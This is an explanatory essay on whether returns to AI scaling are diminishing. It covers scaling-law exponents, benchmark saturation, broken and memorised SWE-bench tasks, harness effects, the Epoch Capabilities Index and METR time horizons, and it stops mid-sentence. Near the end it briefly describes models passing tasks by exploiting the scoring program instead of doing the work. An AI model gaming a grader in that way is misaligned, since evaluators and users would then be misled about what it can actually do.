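# Telling from benchmark, user and release data whether returns to AI scaling are diminishing

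## What would it mean for returns to scaling to be diminishing?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Companies have improved these models largely by scaling, which means training each new model with more computation than the last, on more text, and usually with more parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, journalists began to report in late 2024 that scaling was dead. The launches of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025 revived the claim.

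The claim that returns to scaling are diminishing conflates two questions. The first is about the pace of progress, or how much the best models improve per year from any cause. The second is about returns to compute, or how much models improve when computation is multiplied by a given factor and the methods stay the same. One can rise while the other falls, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the other.

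### How developers build and measure a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, commonly approximated as six per parameter per token. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^23 operations.

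Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training is everything the developer then does to the model before release, mainly fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI's post *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes these techniques as ways to draw out capabilities that pretraining has already created. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provided good evidence for that view at the time, finding that the base and post-trained models did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exams. The model also uses computation each time it answers, called inference compute, which grows quickly when the model writes out long reasoning before giving its answer.

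Loss measures pretraining directly. Developers set aside text that the model has not trained on and check how much probability the model gave to each actual next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 1.92 corresponds, on average, to about as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. Benchmarks measure what people want from a model more closely than loss does, and they also respond to more things. For example, long reasoning greatly raises capability without changing the loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges this limit of loss as a measure, according to Mint's *Explained*.

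### The scaling law

The modern argument starts with Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), who trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varying model size, data and compute. Loss fell as a smooth power law in each, as long as the other two were not the bottleneck, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its ratio of depth to width, hardly mattered. When either size or data was held fixed while the other grew, the gains diminished. The group saw no sign of the main trends flattening at their upper end, but noted that they must flatten eventually because loss cannot reach zero.

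The version in common use now has that bend in it:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

- L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C, provided that the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data.
- E is the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable (after "she opened the", several words are reasonable), so even a perfect predictor would have some loss left.
- A is a constant that sets how much avoidable loss there is at a given amount of compute. It depends on the text and on the methods.
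- a is the exponent, which sets how fast extra compute removes the avoidable part.

The term A·C^(−a) is the reducible loss, the only part of the loss that more compute can reduce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents the law in this form and treats it as a local empirical model whose slope can change between regimes. Nobody has proved that it must hold at the next scale up.

Two years after Kaplan's work, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that developers had been dividing their compute badly. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

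L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A and B are constants specific to this fit. The N term is the penalty for a finite model, and the D term is the penalty for finite training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that when the compute budget grows tenfold, the model should be 5.5 times bigger and the data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each.

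They tested this by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored over 7 percentage points higher on MMLU. With the constants that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) lists for the original fit, the formula gives a loss of about 1.97 for Gopher and 1.92 for Chinchilla. The formula's loss can never go below 1.69, and this small drop accompanied a clearly better model. The improvement required no extra training compute, so it counts toward the pace of progress, not returns to compute.

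### What the exponent implies

If a = 0.05, a low value, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.891, a cut of about 11%. Three tenfold increases take a reducible loss of 1.00 to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.71. The first lowers it by 0.11 and the third by 0.09, but the third requires a hundred times as much additional compute. The decline per operation is much steeper. After the first tenfold increase, one more operation lowers the loss by about an eleventh as much as it would have at the start.

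So each further unit of compute has always reduced the loss by less than the one before. Progress continued because developers multiplied compute instead of adding it in equal units. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible loss falls by 7.7% a year, because 5^(−0.05) is 0.923. The fivefold rate is an assumption. Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, told Transformer that growth of this order might be feasible, but that the tenfold growth that keeping up the old pace of GPT releases would now require was unrealistic.

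The result depends heavily on the exponent.

| Exponent a | Cut in reducible loss per tenfold compute | Cut per year if compute grows fivefold | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | 7.7% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 21% | 15% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.155 | 30% | 22% | about 90 times |
| 0.178 | 34% | 25% | about 50 times |

The top row takes its exponent, 0.05, from Kaplan and colleagues, but they fitted it to the total loss, using a formula without the floor E. Pearce and Song show that the missing floor, the small size of Kaplan's models and a narrower way of counting parameters together explain why later estimates differ so much. The bottom two rows use the exponents for reducible loss that follow from Hoffmann's original fit and from a later correction of it. For a formula that includes a floor, 0.155 to 0.178 is a better guide than 0.05,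 which is too pessimistic.

Critics of scaling usually quote the more pessimistic numbers. The philosopher Toby Ord told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that every halving of the remaining error takes a million times as much compute, the figure in the top row of the table. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* adds that the famous graphs obscure this because both axes are logarithmic, so very large increases in compute for each improvement appear as a steady downward line. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) uses an exponent of 0.1 to derive a factor of 1,024 for halving the loss, and calls the regime unsustainable.

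They also answer the objection about the floor by pointing out that once a formula includes one, the total loss flattens as scale grows, because the constant part comes to dominate. With an underlying exponent of one third, a floor of just 1% of the starting loss becomes the larger part of the loss after roughly a millionfold increase in scale. The algebra is right, but the result is less damning than it sounds. By Hoffmann's fit, 1.69 of Chinchilla's 1.92 is floor, so no amount of compute could halve the total. A tenfold increase would remove 30% of the reducible part but only 3.5% of the total. Both percentages describe the same improvement, and neither shows whether it is worth the electricity. That depends on what a model with slightly lower loss can do, which the formula doesn't measure.

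### Five meanings of "scaling is slowing"

A person who reports that scaling is slowing may have any of five claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Data that could confirm it | Data that could not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Built-in diminishing returns: each added unit of compute lowers loss by less | Losses of models that share data and methods and differ in compute | Yearly benchmark records; user opinion |
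| 2. Broken law: loss is worse than the scaling law predicts | The final loss of a large run, against a forecast from smaller runs of the same kind | Benchmark scores; a disappointing launch; losses that developers measured on different texts |
| 3. Falling returns in capability: a tenfold increase in compute buys less ability than before | Scores on tests with headroom, for models that differ only in training compute | Loss alone; comparisons of models with different post-training or inference compute |
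| 4. Slower pace: the best models improve less per year | The best results by date, over several years, on a scale that does not run out | Loss curves; the size of one training run; one weak release |
| 5. Falling value: users get less out of each gain in capability | Results at work, or willingness to pay, for models whose difference in capability is known | Benchmark scores alone; total revenue, which also moves with prices and the number of users |

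Built-in diminishing returns are real and have long been known. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Kaplan and colleagues with formalising them, and the arguments of Ord and of Succi and colleagues are mainly about them. They may be a good reason to doubt the economics of scaling, but they cannot be evidence that something changed in 2024, because the same law held when GPT-3 and GPT-4 were impressing people.

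A break in the scaling law would be a notable finding, and GPT-4's training shows how to test for one. OpenAI took runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted their losses with a curve that levels off at a minimum loss. It fixed its forecast shortly after the main run started, and GPT-4's final loss matched it. If another developer repeated this and the final loss missed the forecast, that would be evidence of a break, though the miss could also come from a shortage of fresh text or a fault in the training run.

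Leaving out the floor can also easily produce a false alarm. Suppose that someone extends Kaplan's exponent in a straight line from Chinchilla's loss of 1.92. The line predicts a loss of 1.71 after a tenfold increase in compute, while the formula with a floor predicts 1.85, so a model that followed the formula exactly would seem to fall far short. After two tenfold increases the line reaches 1.53, which is impossible because it is below the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two in six models of the Pythia series. The exact floor is also unknown. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of Hoffmann's data, led to a revised estimate of 1.82 instead of 1.69, which considerably reduces the loss that seemed left to remove.

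Diminishing returns in capability are a separate question from diminishing returns in loss, because the two measures are only loosely related. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss have similar abilities if they trained on the same mix of data, even when their architectures differ. But the relationship between loss and ability varies greatly between tasks, and on some tasks ability does not rise steadily as loss falls. Loss predicts ability less well when the training data differs. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models with similar losses often perform very differently on particular tasks. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, OpenAI found that larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so before 2023 returns to compute on that task would have appeared negative.

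There is some direct, small-scale evidence for declining returns in ability. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on simple exercises such as addition and found that larger models solved harder problems, but that capability rose less than proportionally to the number of parameters. Here again, the curve flattens along its whole length. To show that returns have got worse, one would need to find that recent increases in scale add less capability than the earlier part of the curve predicts.

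### How the claims come apart

Claims 3, 4 and 5 are distinct, as simple arithmetic shows, although they are the ones people most often treat as interchangeable. Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points on a trustworthy scale of capability, and compute grows fivefold a year. A fivefold increase is about 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the best model gains about 7 points a year.

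Suppose the return on a tenfold increase in compute now falls by 30%, to 7 points. If developers grow compute tenfold a year, the best model still gains 7 points a year, so a chart of the best model's score by date would not show the drop. Better methods could also hide it, and users would notice no difference in either case.

Suppose again that each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, but a chip shortage slows the growth of compute to twofold a year. Progress falls to 3 points a year, even though each tenfold increase still adds 10 points. Something similar seems to have happened with GPT-5. Earlier GPT models had used roughly a hundred times the compute of their predecessors, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer attributes this to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Disappointment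 with GPT-5, justified or not, was therefore poor evidence about what a hundredfold larger pretraining run would have achieved. Pachocki's complaint at the launch of GPT-5.5, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, was also about pace, and he promised much larger gains to come.

Value to users can fall while the other two hold steady. Suppose scores still rise by 10 points per tenfold step and 7 points a year, and someone uses a model to tidy up emails. If last year's model already did this well, the next 7 points don't help that person. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 hints at this effect. GPT-4 scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth, but when human labellers compared single answers to prompts that users had sent, they preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them, and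 the much more capable model brought no visible gain on the rest.

A small improvement in a model can also make a large practical difference. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, described GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements that nevertheless crossed an "invisible capability line", so that they could solve a whole class of harder coding problems.

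## When does a flattening benchmark score reflect the model, and when the test?

Every benchmark has a maximum score, so the scores of improving models must flatten eventually. Suppose that a model's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty, and follows a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that exam statisticians commonly use. The natural unit of ability on this curve is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct answers. A model that gains exactly one logit a year produces these scores:

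| Year | Ability in logits | Score | Gain over the year | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 12% | | 88% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 points | 73% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 points | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 points | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points | 12% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 points | 5% |

The yearly gain shrinks from 23 points to 7 even though the underlying progress is constant. At the bottom of the curve, the gain grows from 15 points to 23, which wrongly suggests that progress is accelerating. Counting errors instead makes the slowdown in years 4 to 6 look like a speed-up, because wrong answers fall by 46% in year 4, 56% in year 5 and 60% in year 6.

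Converting scores to logits removes much, but not all, of this false slowdown, because real tests differ in how difficult their questions are and how many there are at each level. If a third of a test is easy and the rest is very hard, scores will stall at about a third until models can answer some of the harder questions. So a plateau far below 100% can also come from the test.

### Saturated benchmarks

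Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how many widely used tests can still separate the best models. They assembled 60 text benchmarks, mostly from the reports that major developers publish with their models, and recorded the top five scores on each. They divided the gap between the first and fifth scores by its standard error to get a ratio R, then computed a saturation index, exp(−R²). An index near 1 means the five models are statistically indistinguishable. On 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation.

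The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those older than five years, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, and so were those written by experts. Keeping the questions secret made no measurable difference, but this is weak evidence because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

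Scores may still be rising on the nearly half of benchmarks counted as saturated, because the index compares rival models at one date. If five companies improve in step, their models could all score about 60% this year and 75% next year, and the index would be high both times. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, where the top models bunch near the ceiling, from stagnation, where they bunch lower down, but their index can't separate the two because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling.

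The count also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions, n, with its square root in the formula, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating. For a test of 500 questions on which the top five models score between 77% and 80%, the saturation index is 0.94 ("very high") with the square root but 0.26 ("low") with the full 500. In the group's own sensitivity check, switching to the full n left the ranking of benchmarks mostly intact (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the count.

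### Faulty questions

A question with a wrong reference answer lowers the maximum score a model can get by answering correctly. As models improve, such questions account for a growing share of their remaining failures, so scores can flatten even while the models keep getting better.

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case. It consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. In the six months to early 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description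 never mentioned. One test rejected correct fixes unless they named a new function `get_annotation`. Others checked whether the fix also repaired faults that the description left out.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the real ceiling was 83.6%, and the record was already within 3 points of it. The 6-point gain in those six months would then be rapid progress that looks like a plateau when measured against 100%. Failures fell by about a quarter across the whole benchmark, from 25.1% to 19.1%, but on the solvable problems alone they would have fallen by more than two thirds, from 10.4% to 3.2%.

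Tests can also be too lax and pass incomplete work, which raises scores without any real improvement in the model. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks, as the replacement. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the tasks broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

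These figures imply that models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 tasks. If 200 of the 731 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Lax tests explain some of these passes. The agents' review found lax tests in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks (about 30), and the engineers found them in 9.4% (about 69). The rest of the passes probably came from memory, copying and good guesses about unstated requirements. Broken tasks can't explain the whole rise from 23.3% to 80.3%, but the last 10 points or so are not trustworthy.

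Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected version of a benchmark of very hard math problems, following an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correcting wrong reference answers raises scores even though no model has changed, so a chart that joins the old scores to the new ones shows false progress.

### Contamination

When test questions or their solutions are in the training data, a model can score well by remembering them. This usually makes the model look like a bigger advance than it is. It can also make progress seem to slow later, if a better model trained on clean data scores no higher than an older model that had seen the answers.

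OpenAI first noticed signs that models had memorized parts of SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the problem for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

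This proves exposure, but the post doesn't estimate how many points it added. Thirty-one tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole six-month gain in the record. The faulty tests may therefore have hidden rapid progress, and the recorded gain may have come from memorization. The series can't show which effect was larger, so its flattening was poor evidence for either side of the argument about scaling.

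Keeping a benchmark secret helps only if models also can't find the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI audited it, because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the record of every change to the code).

### Harness and sampling error

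A harness is the software, tools and settings used to run a model on a test. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, attributes the lower score to the standard harness it uses for every developer's models. It attributes the higher score to a harness with features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's working context. The model was the same, so none of the 37-point difference came from training.

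A harness can distort a trend in either direction. If last year's score came from a plain harness and this year's from an elaborate one, the chart exaggerates the advance. If the tester keeps an old harness that cuts off a new model's long reasoning, the chart shows a false slowdown. The usual remedy is to run every model in the same harness, as *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes for the Center for AI Safety's public dashboard. A uniform harness is right for measuring returns to training compute. For measuring the pace of progress, using the best harness available at each date is also fair, because better harnesses are part of that progress.

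Sampling error can also create either illusion. A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and a score of p on n questions has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 50% on 43 problems, the size of the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error is 7.6 points. If their errors were independent, two models at that level would need to differ by about 21 points for the gap to be significant at the usual 95% level. When both models answer the same questions, some of the error cancels, so a smaller gap is enough.

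A slowdown is harder to detect than a difference between two scores, because it is a change in the gain. Measuring it takes three scores, s₁, s₂ and s₃, to calculate (s₃ − s₂) − (s₂ − s₁). The middle score enters twice, so the standard error is √6, or about 2.4, times that of a single score. This is about 19 points on a test with 43 problems and 5.5 points on one with 500. A drop in the yearly gain from 12 points to 6 on a 500-question test is therefore compatible with no slowdown.

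Charts of record scores have an extra bias because they favor lucky results. A lucky record shows up as a jump, followed by a plateau when slightly better models fail to beat it.

### The choice of metric

Even if a benchmark's questions are perfect, its scoring method can change the shape of the curve. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), about the apparent jumps in ability that researchers had reported as models grew. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Raising p from 50% to 70% barely moves the score, from 0.1% to 2.8%, but raising it from 70% to 90% takes the score from 2.8% to 35%, which looks like a sudden jump in ability.

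Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. When they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a measure of how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump in scores became a smooth improvement. A flat stretch near zero may therefore conceal steady progress, and the surge that follows need not mean that progress accelerated. But the smooth measure isn't always the right one. An accountant has no use for a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so for many purposes a model's usefulness does change suddenly, even though the model itself improves gradually.

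### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, applied similar arithmetic to the top of the scale. They considered a task that consists of many steps and fails at the first wrong one. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Setting p^H equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

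H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of one half, the results are:

| Accuracy per step | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a single-step benchmark score, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. When step accuracy p is close to 1, the feasible length H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. For the length to double from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. On a short-task benchmark, those doublings would appear as gains of 21, 13, 8 and 4 points.

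Sinha and colleagues state that the argument assumes accuracy is constant and independent across steps, and that the model never corrects a mistake. To see what happens in practice, they gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of 100 common words, then supplied one word per turn. The model only had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total, so the task required no outside knowledge or planning.

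The assumption of constant accuracy failed badly. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best of the openly available Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this part of the study, a 32-billion-parameter model that answered without writing out any reasoning, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce the same drop.

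The group found part of the reason by editing the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did on later turns, and making models larger did not fix this. But the Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out long working before each answer, kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The formula is therefore too optimistic for models that answer at once, and more accurate for those that reason first. It can be too pessimistic where a model can notice and undo its errors, as a programmer does after a failed test.

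Larger models lasted considerably longer, and Sinha and colleagues saw no sign that this benefit was diminishing. They had at most four sizes from any one family, so they sensibly declined to fit a scaling law. They also acknowledged that success on such a simple task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

Their result is a good reason to distrust short, nearly saturated tests, but it doesn't eliminate diminishing returns to compute. If, for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute cut step errors by 30%, the same proportion by which it cuts the reducible loss in Hoffmann's original fit, the longest feasible task would become about 1.4 times longer each time. Task length would grow steadily with each multiplication of compute, but each added unit of compute would still contribute less. Errors may also have a floor. If 0.5% of steps are impossible to get right, for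 example because the instructions are ambiguous, progress on the other steps can't extend the length beyond about 139 steps.

### An argument for a wall, examined

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) makes one of the most explicit cases that a benchmark curve reveals a limit to scaling. It uses MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the multiple-choice test MMLU.

1. Shukla draws an S-shaped curve of accuracy against training compute, anchored on two models: Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 10^24 operations, and Anthropic's Claude 4.1, at about 10^25.
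2. The conversion from compute to loss, and from loss to accuracy, uses an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues.
3. The curve reaches 90%, which Shukla treats as a stand-in for human-level general intelligence, at about 10^25 operations, and levels off near 95%.
4. The gain from a tenfold increase in compute is about 12 points at 10^25 operations, 3 points at 10^26 and less than 1 point beyond 10^27.
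5. Scale alone is therefore no longer the way to general intelligence.

An S-curve needs at least a midpoint, a steepness and a ceiling. Two models can't determine all of these, so the analyst has to choose the ceiling. The fitted gains then have to shrink as the curve approaches it, regardless of how the models are improving. The imaginary model that gains one logit a year would reach the same limit in its sixth year. Shukla reports similar results from several other families of curve, but the ones named (Gompertz, Richards and Morgan-Mercer-Flodin) also level off, so their agreement adds little evidence.

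Shukla also uses the wrong exponent for compute. In Hoffmann's formula, 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters. The same fit implies an exponent of 0.155 for compute, well outside the 25% margin that Shukla allows on either side of 0.34. With 0.34, a tenfold increase in compute removes 54% of the reducible loss instead of 30%. Other things equal, this makes the whole rise of the curve happen over too narrow a range of compute, so gains come too fast and end too soon.

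The reported numbers are also inconsistent. One passage puts the gain at 1 to 2 points per tenfold increase, and another puts it at 12 points for models at the current scale. If the rate of gain starts at 12 points per tenfold increase and shrinks by a factor of 3.6 with each further tenfold increase, as the paper reports, the remaining gains add up to about 9 points. Starting from 90%, the curve would level off near 99%, not 95%.

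Even if all of these problems were fixed, the comparison couldn't isolate what compute contributes, because the models come from different companies, with different data, post-training and inference compute, and the scores are mostly reported by the developers themselves. The comparison supports only a forecast that MMLU-Pro scores will rise little from here. That is almost certainly right, but a similar forecast would be right for any multiple-choice test on which the best models already score around 90%.

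### When a flat score is informative

Some flat scores do reflect the models. A person who wants to use one as evidence can check for it in advance.

- Find the real ceiling. Experts should examine the questions that every leading model fails, since faults concentrate there, and also a sample of the passes, since lax marking hides among them. A plateau at 60% on a test with a verified ceiling of 98% means far more than one at 81% on SWE-bench Verified.
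- Recalculate the trend as logits or as the fall in errors, measured against that ceiling. If the slowdown disappears, it was a matter of units.
- Make sure that the test is large enough to reveal the slowdown in question. For scores near 50%, detecting a 10-point drop in the yearly gain at two standard errors takes about 600 questions, if errors are independent.
- Rerun the old models alongside the new ones, with one harness and one limit on inference compute. Then give each model the best harness for it, to see whether the plateau belongs to the model or to the setup.
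- Write fresh questions of the same kind after the newest model's training data ends. If old models do much worse on these than on the published set while the new model doesn't, contamination was hiding progress.
- Score partial success as well as complete success, and lengthen the tasks. A model that is flat on ten-step problems may still be improving quickly on hundred-step ones.
- Look for the same plateau on other tests of the same skill. Combined measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizons extend this idea to many tasks at once.

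If a plateau remains after all of these checks, the best models have probably stopped improving at that skill, or nearly so. The plateau is then evidence that progress has slowed, but it doesn't measure returns to compute.

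## Do measures that combine many tests show progress slowing?

On most measures that combine many tests, the best models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before. The two most relevant here are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges scores from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model, and the time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of task it can complete. Their makers designed both to keep rising after any single test reaches its ceiling. Both measure how fast models improve over time, but not how much improvement a given increase in training compute produces.

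### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The best models of 2022 and 2026 have few useful tests in common, because a test that suits one is too hard or too easy for the other. Epoch AI gets around this by assuming that each model has a single ability and that each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The logistic curve described earlier links them to the scores:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the ability of model m, which becomes its ECI.
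- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, meaning the ability at which a model scores 50%.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope. It is steep when the questions are about equally hard, and shallow when they range from easy to very hard.
- σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI then looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that most closely reproduce all the recorded scores at once. One edition used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

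When one model is run on two tests, its scores help place both tests on a single scale of difficulty. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, so its ability must lie well above the difficulty of GSM8K and well below that of OTIS Mock AIME. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME and 27% on the much harder FrontierMath, which links those two tests in the same way. GPT-5 can therefore be placed on the same scale as LLaMA-7B, an early 2023 model that scored 11% on GSM8K, without running both models on the same test.

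A difficulty of 138 and a slope of 0.25 describe OTIS Mock AIME fairly well. These are rough values for illustration, not Epoch's own estimates.

| Model | ECI | Score from the formula | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 128.4 | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4.5 | 136.5 | 41% | 38% |
| o3 | 144.3 | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-5 | 149.6 | 95% | 91% |

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore has to fix two points on the scale, and it chose 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. In late 2025, it calculated that the record score had been rising each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

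The index has the same faults as the benchmarks it combines. Developers can tune models to popular tests, and some of the scores come from the developers themselves. A single number also can't show that a model is very good at math but poor at everything else.

The combined score is least precise at the frontier, where few tests are still hard enough to be informative. In the data that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the 90% interval is about 3 points wide for o3 and more than 6 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the top scorer. Estimates also change when new scores arrive. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one edition and 153.1 in a later one, so anyone who compares scores from different editions could mistake a recalculation for a change in the pace of progress.

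### How METR measures a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI ability in human working time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) describes the method.

1. METR assembles tasks and records how long each one takes a skilled person. The set that Ge and colleagues describe has 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they range from very short exercises to research problems of about eight hours.
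2. Each model attempts the tasks, and METR records which ones it completes.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, p = σ(β · (ln h − ln t)). Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.
4. When t equals h, p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of h against each record model's release date. A straight line on that plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. METR's original fit gave a doubling every seven months since 2019.

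A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, depends heavily on the success rate required. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, the model's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success. At 80% it was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. If Opus 4.5 had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes, so task length is only part of what makes a task hard for a model.

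Those two horizons imply a β of about 0.58, a very flat curve on which doubling a task's length reduces the odds of success by only a third. On such a flat curve, a small change in the success rate moves the horizon a long way. An error that raised the measured success rate from 50% to 55% would lengthen the horizon by about 40%.

This is why METR's intervals are so wide. Epoch AI's table of METR results gives Opus 4.5 an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and METR attributed the upper limit to limited test data. GPT-5, released three and a half months earlier, has an interval from 1 hour 7 minutes to 4 hours 31 minutes. The intervals overlap, so they alone don't prove that the newer model was better. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the overlap suggests, because METR tested both models on the same tasks, and an unrepresentative choice of tasks would shift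 both horizons in the same direction.

The horizon also depends on how METR scores cheating. A model can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose that a model honestly completes 50% of its attempts at five-hour tasks, cheats its way to a pass on another 10% and fails the rest. With the same β, and the same shift in the odds at other lengths, its horizon would be:

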